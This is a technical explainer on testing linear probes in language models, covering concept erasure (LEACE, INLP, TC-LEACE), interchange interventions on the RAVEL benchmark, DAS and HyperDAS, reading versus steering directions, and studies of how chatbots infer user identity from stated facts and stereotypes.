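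The zero-covariance condition also explains why the test works. Suppose the activation at "Merkel" holds no information about language beyond whether the name sounds German or Italian. Then, within each type of name, German and Italian speakers have the same average activation. Erasure makes the averages for the two types of name equal, so German and Italian speakers have equal averages overall, and a linear probe for language does no better than chance.

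If the probe still works on held-out people, the activation probably holds something beyond the labeled cue. This could be the recalled fact or, as with balancing the data, another cue that the labels miss.

### A worked example

In the invented data set, 80% of people have a name that matches their language. The variable a is +1 for German speakers and −1 for Italian speakers, and z is +1 for German-sounding names and −1 for Italian-sounding ones. If both languages and both types of name are equally common, the correlation between a and z is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

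Suppose the activation has two dimensions, one for each variable, so h = (a, z). Then

Cov(h, z) = (0.6, 1)

r(h) = (a, z) − z (0.6, 1) = (a − 0.6z, 0)

| Language | Type of name | Share of people | a − 0.6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German-sounding | 40% | 0.4 |
| German | Italian-sounding | 10% | 1.6 |
| Italian | German-sounding | 10% | −1.6 |
| Italian | Italian-sounding | 40% | −0.4 |

What remains has zero covariance with the type of name, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and its correlation with a is 0.64 / √0.64 = 0.8. It is positive for every German speaker and negative for every Italian speaker, so a new probe can still identify everyone's language.

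INLP does worse here. If its first classifier uses only the second dimension, the projection leaves (*a*, 0). But a person's language still predicts the type of name 80% of the time, so INLP runs another round and removes *a* as well.

LEACE can also remove the attribute itself. Suppose the model has a single direction for "German", and the activation along it is 2a + z, where a is the person's language and z is the sound of their name. Its values are 3 and 1 for German speakers and −1 and −3 for Italian speakers, so a probe can identify everyone's language. But the activation along this direction covaries with the type of name, so LEACE removes the direction completely. A new probe then does no better than chance, just as it would if the activation had held only the sound of the name. A probe's failure after erasure is therefore much weaker evidence than its success.

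### Damage to correlated features

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe for one feature tends to use correlated features too, and they show how this affects INLP. Its classifier for the cue relies partly on the attribute, so the first projection mixes the two, and later projections can't undo this. With enough rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the activation.

They tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the cue, by using only training examples in which it never varied. Removing the cue should not have affected these classifiers. One of them judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the cue was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tried, except zero.

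Stopping INLP early can make a classifier depend on a cue it previously ignored. Kumar and colleagues found this in a synthetic task where the cue and the right answer agreed 80% of the time. By the round in which accuracy began to drop, changing the cue in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. They kept these classifiers fixed after the projection. A retrained probe can adapt to some of the mixing, but it can't recover information that the projection removed.

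To check whether a classifier still uses the cue, they propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − I / I*|

I is the classifier's accuracy on incongruent cases, and I* is the accuracy on those cases of a classifier trained on examples in which the cue never varies. If a mother-tongue probe classifies 56% of the incongruent cases correctly and the comparison probe classifies 80% correctly, the score is 0.3. A score of 0 would mean that the cue does not lower accuracy on those cases.

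LEACE avoids part of the problem because it uses covariances instead of a trained classifier, and it removes far fewer directions. But it can still erase information that is only correlated with the confound. If the activation in the worked example held only a, with no trace of how the name sounds, its covariance with z would still be 0.6, and LEACE would erase the recalled language.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a variant that erases the cue while preserving the activations' covariance with the attribute. This helps when the classifier stays fixed or is trained with a penalty on large weights. But they also prove that a linear probe retrained without such a penalty makes the same predictions after any projection that removes the same directions, so their method and LEACE would give the same result in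 this test. Their method also can't separate a cue and an attribute that share one direction.

A more relevant change is to remove different directions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, introduce task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the cue's covariance with the activations separately within each attribute group:

Cov(h, z | a) = 0 for each value of a

In the worked example, this turns (a, z) into (a, 0.6a), which contains only the language. The table shows how accurate a mother-tongue probe would be in each version of the example, where guessing gives 50%:

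| What the activation holds | Before erasure | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of name only, z | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Language only, a | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Both, in separate directions, (a, z) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, in one direction, 2a + z | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When an activation encodes only the language, TC-LEACE keeps that information, while LEACE removes it. Neither method helps when the language and the probed property share a direction. In this example, balancing the data before fitting LEACE would give the same results as TC-LEACE.

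He and colleagues tested image models, not language models. In chest X-rays, they erased information about whether a chest tube was present, which is strongly correlated with a collapsed lung. A linear probe's AUROC for detecting the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which made the erasure less reliable in that group. Like balancing, TC-LEACE needs enough people in every combination of language and name type.

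### What a linear eraser leaves behind

LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the cue. In the worked example, the values after erasure are −1.6 and 0.4 for German-sounding names, and −0.4 and 1.6 for Italian-sounding names. A nonlinear classifier could therefore identify every name's type. Among German speakers alone, even a linear classifier could do this by separating 0.4 from 1.6.

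He and colleagues prove that some of this leakage is unavoidable. When the cue and the attribute are correlated, an eraser that hides the cue from linear classifiers overall but keeps the attribute linearly readable must leave the cue linearly readable within at least one attribute group.

Nonlinear traces can be strong. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy. He et al. used LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photos of faces. On new photos, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, but neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

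It is best to keep the mother-tongue probe linear. A linear probe must fail if the activation holds only the cue, but a nonlinear one might succeed by using what is left of the name's sound. Even a linear probe's outputs need care when there are many possible languages. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a classifier with more than two classes can sometimes recover an erased cue indirectly.

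Researchers also need to check the erasure on new people. LEACE's formula guarantees that a linear probe for the cue scores exactly at chance on the data used to fit it. On new data, some of the cue can remain, especially when the activations have many dimensions and the training set is small. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 people, this could be a serious problem. But LEACE needs labels only for the cue, so a researcher could fit it on a much longer list of similar names, including those of people whose mother tongue isn't on record.

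Several newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well:

- *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the distributions of the groups match and projects the activations onto fewer dimensions. The fewer it keeps, the harder the cue is to recover.
- *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) minimizes the statistical dependence between activations and cue. It shows that earlier nonlinear methods left men and women distinguishable within each profession.
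- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and proves that it removes the cue under certain assumptions about the whole population.

Nonlinear erasure methods were built mainly to keep classifiers from using sensitive attributes, and they are less suited to testing a probe. They can rearrange an activation so that a linear probe can read information it couldn't read before. The success of a probe trained after erasure would then be weaker evidence about the original activation.

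### Erasure at one position

If a researcher erases the cue and probes for the attribute in the same activation, other tokens can't restore the cue, because no attention takes place between the two steps. They can restore it if the model keeps computing after the erasure. For example, if a researcher erases the type of name at "is" after layer 10 and probes "is" after layer 20, attention in the layers between can copy the sound of the surname from "Merkel" again.

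*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured how much of an erased property later layers recover. It used INLP to remove parts of speech from the words' activations at one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the later layers. After removal at any one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than usual. The erasure left BERT's special tokens unchanged, such as the one that marks the start of the text, so attention could have copied the information from them. Later layers could also have rebuilt it from nonlinear traces.

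Erasing at every position may not be enough either. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to all tokens after the first block of a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. The erased property was how far a galaxy's light spreads. After the next attention step, a linear probe still predicted it with an R² of 0.909, versus 0.912 without erasure. The model probably rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces, since the eraser had covered every position.

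Belrose and colleagues use concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the next layer on the erased activations, fit the next eraser on the result, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original model's activations wouldn't work reliably, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive.

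Scrubbing can change a model considerably. Removing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. A mother-tongue probe might fail in a model damaged that much because the model could no longer recall facts. The type of a name is a much narrower property than part of speech, so scrubbing it may do less harm, but Belrose and colleagues left such narrow cases to future work.

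Scrubbing also requires a label for the cue at every token. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) notes that such labels are often unavailable for models that generate text. Names are easier to label than most properties. In "Angela Merkel", the label at "Angela" should reflect only the first name, because the causal mask hides the surname at that point. Every token from "Merkel" onwards can carry the label of the full name.

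## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

If a mother-tongue probe still works after a researcher has erased information about the type of name, the activation at "Merkel" probably holds more than the sound of the surname. But the model may still get its answer from somewhere other than that activation. To find out, researchers change the information in the activation and check whether the answer changes with it.

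The test should change only the part of the activation at "Merkel" that the probe reads. If the model then gives another mother tongue but still calls her a politician, that part controls the model's answer about her mother tongue but not about her occupation. Replacing the whole activation with one from "Gates" is too crude, because it changes her mother tongue, occupation and birthplace all at once.

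A probe shortcut should fail this test. If only the probe connects "Schmidt" with German, changing what the probe reads won't change the model's answer. A name-based guess can pass the first half of the test, because the model uses it. But changing a feature for Italian-sounding names would probably change the model's answers about nationality and birthplace as well as mother tongue.

### Swapping one attribute

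The test needs two prompts. The base prompt asks the question, and the source prompt supplies the new value. Let A be a matrix whose rows are k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The swap is

h′ = h_base + AᵀA (h_source − h_base)

AᵀA keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions, so the rest of the base activation stays the same. The model then continues from h′. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to part of an activation. The chosen directions together form a feature.

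Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for such swaps from five types of entity:

| Type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
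| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

The experiments on Llama 2 7B used only 2,800 entities and the prompts that the model handled best, on which it was 94% to 97% accurate. Every swap took place at the last token of the entity's name. The source prompt could be about any attribute or be a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the entity, so a feature could not depend on the source prompt being about the right attribute.

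Suppose a researcher has a candidate feature for "country" and wants to change the country the model associates with Paris to Japan. The source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city".

| Base prompt | Answer before the swap | Answer if only the country changes | Answer if everything changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe | Asia |
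| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |

The first prompt alone can't tell a country feature from a feature that simply means "Tokyo". The other two can. Huang and colleagues turn this into three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's own value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.
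- **Disentangle** = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

In an invented example, the country changes in 70% of swaps. The continent stays the same in 50% of them, the language in 40%, the latitude and longitude in 80% each, and the time zone in 50%. Iso is then 60%, and the Disentangle score is 65%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap that does nothing scores almost 50%. It never changes the target, so Cause is about 0, but it leaves everything else unchanged, so Iso is about 95%. Replacing the whole activation could also score about 50%, by changing everything. A Disentangle score is therefore hard to interpret without the Cause and Iso scores.

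### A swap with a misleading name

RAVEL doesn't sort its entities by whether their names suggest the right answer, so a high score could still come from a name-based guess that the model uses. Entities with misleading names would help distinguish such guesses from learned facts. One test would be to copy the mother-tongue feature from the last token of the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi's name into "Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". If the answer becomes "French", the feature carries what the model has learned about Ceccaldi's language; if it becomes "Italian", the feature carries what his surname suggests. A second prompt should be used to check that Merkel's occupation hasn't changed to actor.

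The test separates the two only if the model answers "French" when asked about Ceccaldi directly. RAVEL would drop him if the model usually answered wrongly, but a newer method could keep him in the data. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the expected result of each swap from the model's own answers. The researcher supplies only a list of possible answers, here languages, and a rule for how the swap should change the model's preferences among them. On science questions, a feature trained this way followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a feature trained on the correct answers. For people with misleading names, researchers could use this method to find the feature behind a wrong guess as well as the one behind a recalled fact.

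### Probe directions do poorly

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the directions to swap:

- **Probe directions.** The method, a relaxed linear adversarial probe, looks for the directions whose removal most hurts a linear classifier for the attribute. It is closely related to the erasure methods, except that the researcher swaps the directions instead of deleting them.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Wikipedia sentences, then used a linear classifier to pick the features that predict the attribute. The autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, which adds some error to every swap.
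- **Masking.** This method learns which individual dimensions of the activation to swap.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS).** Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. It trains the directions on the swap itself.

For the Paris example, DAS runs the model with the swap in place and adjusts the directions A to minimize

L_Cause = −log P(Japan | "Paris is in the country of", swap from Tokyo)

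It does this over many pairs of cities while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss rewards changing the country but doesn't penalize changing the language. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which also rewards keeping the other answers:

L = L_Cause + average of L_Iso over the other attributes

Here L_Iso is the same kind of loss for a prompt such as "People in Paris speak", with "French" as the right answer.

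The table gives the Disentangle scores, in percent, at the best layer for each method. One test used entities that were not in the training data, and the other used familiar entities with new prompt wordings.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
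| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masking, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On new entities, swapping probe directions scored about as well as a swap that does nothing. Yet at layer 7, linear probes identified the continent of 96% of new cities, the country of 78% and the language of 60%. The probe accuracies are for one early layer and the swap scores are for the best layer, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. Still, they show that a probe can often read an attribute even when swapping the probe's directions fails to change that attribute by itself.

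The same probes also illustrate memorization. With familiar entities in new wordings, they were 99% to 100% accurate on every attribute, including the past tense of verbs, where their accuracy on new verbs was 0%.

DAS and masking had an advantage because they trained on the model's answers after a swap, whereas the probe method used only activations and labels. This training makes their features better candidates for what the model uses, but it also gives the methods more opportunity to find an artificial way of changing the answer, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

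### Later results

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which includes a version of RAVEL with the country, continent and language of cities. The benchmark covers both the last token of the city's name and the final prompt token, but their summary does not separate the scores by position. Each score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer, whether that is a changed or an unchanged one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer:

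| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Masking | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

DAS was again the best of the original methods, and in the smaller Gemma 2 2B it scored 85, 67 and 70. For language, swapping selected autoencoder features did no better than replacing the entire activation. *C²R* (2026) describes a newer way of training sparse autoencoders, which left their RAVEL scores about the same.

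The two nonlinear variants came from one team and raised the scores for country and language by 9 to 15 points. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method, like a large probe, may find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The neural network did no better than the simpler variant, so most of the gain doesn't need that much flexibility, but neither result has a control that would rule this concern out.

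In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the directions for each swap. This network takes as input the model's activations and a description such as "the country of a city". They compared HyperDAS with multi-task DAS on Llama 3 8B, where multi-task DAS always used the last token of the name. One version of HyperDAS can copy from one token of a name and write to another, while a symmetric version encourages choosing the same token for both.

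| Method | Cities: Cause / Iso | Nobel laureates: Cause / Iso | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 / 77.9 | 56.0 / 93.5 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 70.8 / 93.9 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 / 90.9 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 76.9 |

The improvement is large for cities but almost absent for Nobel laureates, the only named people in the benchmark. For laureates, the average of the Cause and Iso scores is 74.8 with multi-task DAS and 75.3 with HyperDAS. Even the better methods change a laureate's intended attribute in fewer than 60% of cases, so they can't be expected to change a person's mother tongue reliably.

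The results also illustrate the weakness in the combined score. When Sun and colleagues trained one symmetric network on all five types, it changed the target in only 2% to 22% of cases, depending on the type. It still scored 54.8 because it changed almost nothing else.

### Choosing layer and position together

A swap can fail because the model doesn't use the feature or because the researcher made the swap at the wrong token or layer. The right token depends on the layer, since the fact moves from the name to the final token partway through the network.

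At the name, the lowest layers are too early for a swap because the activation there still mostly identifies the name, and the model has not yet computed the separate attributes. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues found that country features from early layers failed on new cities. From layer 8 the Cause score was fairly high, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Sun and colleagues found the peak at around layer 15 in Llama 3 8B, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) chose layer 14 for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models have 32 layers, so the best place to change one attribute at the name seems to be near the middle.

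Swapping activations at the name has little effect in the upper layers, as Agarwal's patching experiments showed, although a probe may still work there. At layers 7, 15 and 29, HyperDAS nearly always copied the attribute from a token of the entity's name in the source prompt, but it wrote to the name in the base prompt consistently only at layer 15. At layer 29 it often wrote to other tokens instead, such as punctuation in structured prompts or the word "is" after the name. So the attribute was still available at the name near the top of the network, but the name was no longer a good place to change it.

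At the final prompt token, the order is reversed. A swap in the lower layers transfers no subject information, and one in the upper layers changes an almost finished answer. The source prompt also matters more. Late in the network, the final token of "The occupation of Daniel Ceccaldi is" holds mostly his occupation, so it may not supply "French" even if the model encodes his mother tongue. For this position, the source prompt should be about the attribute the researcher wants to copy.

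If a probe can read mother tongue at "Merkel" in layer 28 but swaps there have no effect, this does not show that the model ignores the information, because the same feature may have determined the model's answer at layer 15. Comparing probe accuracy with swap results at every layer, for both the name and the final token, would distinguish a feature the model never uses from one it has already used.

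### Attributes that depend on each other

RAVEL counts it as an error if an intervention that changes Paris's country to Japan also changes its continent to Asia. But the country determines the continent, so a consistent model should change both. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the feature was too broad or that the model correctly inferred other attributes from the new country.

Some attributes are harder to separate than others. Swapping the continent feature that ordinary DAS found also changed the time zone in 62% of swaps, and the multi-task version mostly fixed this. Neither version could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and these pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that trained on labels or on answers after swaps. Language and continent could be separated.

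Five methods agree, which suggests that the entanglement is in the model, though all five used the same model and the same token. A mother-tongue feature is likely to be entangled with nationality and country of birth in the same way. Occupation and birth year are better controls, because a change in someone's mother tongue doesn't strongly imply a change in either. If nationality changes too, the result is ambiguous, and the researcher should report it separately instead of averaging it into one score.

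### Hidden effects and artificial ones

A swap can understate a feature's effect because other layers or tokens may carry the same fact. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths to the right answer for most of the facts they tested. Changing "Merkel" at one layer may leave a copy of "German" that was already copied to the final token or that another token still holds. HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53% of cases, which is consistent with facts being stored in several places. Swapping at several places at once can reveal an effect that a single swap misses, but it also disturbs the model more.

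The opposite error is more troublesome because the test appears to succeed. A swap can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Muratore and Mathis credit this warning to Makelov and colleagues. A small invented example shows how it can happen.

Suppose that an activation has two dimensions, (u, d). The first is +1 for German speakers and −1 for Italian speakers, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for everyone, but if it were positive, later layers would raise the score of "German". A probe can read the language perfectly from u, and the model uses neither dimension to answer. Now a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1)/√2, with an Italian speaker as the base and a German speaker as the source:

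(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second dimension is now 1, a value that no real prompt produces, and the model answers "German". The swap changes the answer even though the model ignores u and never uses d. Because DAS searches for directions that change the answer, it could well find this one.

Replacing the whole activation reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. If swapping a few directions changes the model's answer about someone's mother tongue but copying the entire activation from the same source does not, the swap probably works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This check takes very little compute and only needs an activation from a source with the right attribute, taken at the same place in the network.

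Methods that choose their own tokens can also score well without separating any attributes. HyperDAS could have earned high Cause and Iso scores by learning to intervene only when the base prompt asks about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the attribute in the base prompt from the network that picks the tokens. They also penalized pairing one source token with several base tokens. When the penalty was too strong, the network blended many activations into a new one, which is closer to editing the model than to reading it. Even with these precautions, the version that may read from one token and write to another read from the last token of three-token city names in at least 95% of source prompts, but oddly favored writing to the second-to-last. The symmetric version used the last token for both, and is easier to interpret as evidence about where the model keeps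 the fact.

An edit can also control a model's answer without showing where the model computes it. Muratore and Mathis trained features both to pass swap tests and to produce a requested answer without a source prompt. In held-out tests, the features produced 94.8% of the requested answers, more than copying activations from a real prompt did at the same place. An edit that works better than the model's own activations may be pushing them beyond their usual values.

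### Reading directions and steering directions

Artificial routes are one reason to distrust a swap that works. Changing an activation along a probe's direction may not work even if the model uses the attribute, because the direction that best predicts an attribute is often not the one along which the attribute changes the activation.

Suppose, again as an invented example, that an activation is (a + n, n), where a is +1 for German speakers and −1 for Italian speakers, and n is an unrelated property such as how famous the person is. The first number alone is a noisy guide to language. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves a, so its direction is (1, −1). But the activations of a German speaker and an Italian speaker who are equally famous differ by (2, 0).

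Swapping along the probe's direction turns an Italian speaker's activation, (n − 1, n), into (n, n − 1). A German speaker with the same fame would have (n + 1, n). The swap therefore moves the first number only half as far as it should, and it also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with language. The probe still reads the result as fully German, but the model may not, because it may combine the two numbers differently.

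Sadeghi and Becker measured this gap for truthfulness and sentiment. They built a family of directions between the two extremes in the example:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as the probe (1, −1) does. When λ is very large, the direction is the mean difference. They tested each direction as a probe and also steered the model by adding the direction to the activation.

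A larger push usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The mean difference wasn't always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

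These studies give strong evidence that a gap exists, but they tested broad properties of a text and took their directions from a formula rather than from trained probes. None of them ran the same comparison for a fact at the last token of a name. If the gap exists there too, a researcher who swaps along the weights of a mother-tongue probe and sees no change in the answer has learned little about whether the model uses the person's mother tongue. The mean difference between German and Italian speakers would be a better direction to try first, provided that the two groups have the same mix of names. Otherwise, that difference also includes the sound of the surname, and the swap would change both.

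## Stated identity and stereotyped cues

A language model's training text contained facts about Angela Merkel, but usually not about the age, gender, race or income of an ordinary user, so the model has no such facts to recall. If a probe returns "female" for a user, there are three possible reasons: the user said so, the model inferred it from cues such as hobbies, or the probe itself learned to associate those hobbies with women. The user's name is also missing from the text, so researchers can't probe its last token, which would be the obvious choice. The same problems arise with patients in medical notes.

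### Probes for a chatbot's view of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat interface that shows people what the model appears to assume about them. Few real conversations come with labels for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with imagined users, each with an assigned attribute. They then trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B:

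- **Reading probes** use the last token of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is".
- **Control probes** use the last token of the user's final message, with nothing added.

The reading probes generally became more accurate in later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would also rise as attention brought in single telltale words from the conversation.

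The conversations are a bigger problem. The writing model was told to make each one reflect the user's attribute. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that it did so mostly through stereotypes, which makes the effect of the stereotypes impossible to isolate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the wording reveals about the attribute, using a classifier whose only inputs are words and short character sequences.

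| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, text-only classifier | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Accuracy, reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy, control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful steering, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful steering, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

All four reading probes score within the text classifier's 95% confidence interval. The classifier did about as well with only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the imagined users write. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's way of portraying people. The model may still have a representation of its user, but these conversations can't show whether it does, because the attribute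 is so easy to see in the text.

The steering results are better evidence that the probes found something the model uses. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers and asked 30 questions per attribute. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers went with which group. For example, the chatbot suggested direct flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed there were none after being steered towards low socioeconomic status. The control probes were better for steering, although they were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. Sadeghi and Becker measured a similar gap between reading and steering for truthfulness and sentiment.

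Successful steering doesn't show that the model had inferred the user's gender, because a direction that represented topics stereotypically associated with women would also make the answers sound as if they were meant for a woman.

### Separating statements from stereotypes

Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote the user's side of each conversation from templates, so they controlled exactly what it revealed. A user introduces themselves, then asks for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers collected 404 stereotyped items for 12 groups, mostly from social science articles, and a few neutral ones such as bread and watching movies. They found no suitable stereotypes for non-binary people, who appear only in the introductions. The 14,000 conversations fall into four conditions:

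| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No identity stated | Neutral | 250 |
| No identity stated | Stereotyped for one group | 3,000 |
| Identity stated | Neutral | 3,250 |
| Identity stated | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

The last condition corresponds to Daniel Ceccaldi's misleading surname. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design.

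The researchers trained linear probes only on the introductions, followed by the sentence that Chen and colleagues had used. They read the activations after that sentence, presumably at its last token. Each probe had one class per group and a "no information" class for introductions such as "Hello, how are you?". The training data included no hobbies, so the probes couldn't learn to connect clothing design with women. If such a probe returns "female" after a conversation about clothing design, the model's activations for that conversation must resemble its activations for a conversation with a woman.

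The probes reached 100% accuracy on the introductions in all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), which is unsurprising because the introductions state the answer. The researchers also used two measures that don't need a probe. They checked which group the model assigned the highest probability as the next word after the added sentence, and whether the model mentioned a group when it answered questions about the user's identity or questions to which that identity was relevant.

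### How long a stated identity lasts

With neutral topics, the probes measure how well the model keeps a stated fact. The first three columns show how often the probes still returned the stated group after six rounds. The last column shows how often OLMo assigned that group the highest probability.

| Attribute | Gemma, probe | Llama, probe | OLMo, probe | OLMo, most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
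| Age | 87% | 99% | 67% | 87% |
| Gender | 94% | 94% | 44% | 90% |
| Race | 100% | 91% | 75% | 72% |
| Socioeconomic status | 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

OLMo's own predictions show that it usually retains information about the user's gender, even though its probe fails to recover it in more than half of the conversations. Six rounds of conversation probably changed the activations enough that a probe trained on introductions no longer worked well.

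### What stereotypes add

In the next condition, users never state an identity, so any group the probe returns is a guess. The table shows how often the probe returned a given group after six rounds of neutral topics and after six rounds of topics stereotypically associated with that group.

| Stereotyped group | Gemma: neutral → stereotyped | Llama: neutral → stereotyped | OLMo: neutral → stereotyped |
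|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| White | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Female | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Teenager | 0% → 42% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
| High socioeconomic status | 19% → 66% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Low socioeconomic status | 77% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

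Gemma's results are hard to interpret without the neutral baseline, because only an increase over that baseline can reflect stereotypes. Gemma's probe classified the user as male or female in 96% of neutral conversations, when it should have returned "no information". It also classified every user as a child when the topics were neutral, and Llama's probe did so in 90% of cases.

OLMo's probe made the opposite error, missing an inference the model had made. After topics stereotyped for women, the probe never returned "female", yet OLMo itself assigned the highest probability to "female" in 74% of those conversations, up from 16%.

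These guesses affected some answers. When users asked outright what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4% of answers. The guesses had more effect on answers to questions that only touched on identity. After topics stereotyped as Asian, Llama's answers to such questions mentioned Asians and no other group 26% of the time, compared with 2% after neutral topics. One of its stories about the user at "a cultural festival from my culture" featured Korean street food and K-pop.

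### When the two conflict

In the last condition, the stated identity and the stereotypes point to different groups. The table shows the probe results after six rounds for some of the 30 combinations.

| Stated identity | Stereotypes about | Gemma: stated | Gemma: stereotyped | Llama: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Women | 56% | 41% | 61% |
| Female | Men | 69% | 29% | 55% |
| Non-binary | Women | 37% | 60% | 89% |
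| Black | Hispanic people | 24% | 74% | 99% |
| Asian | White people | 99% | 1% | 82% |
| Older adult | Teenagers | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| High socioeconomic status | People of low status | 83% | 17% | 77% |

Gender stereotypes misled the probes in both models, while most racial stereotypes misled only Gemma's. The hobbies come after the introduction, so they can't change its activations, and the conflict arises only at later tokens.

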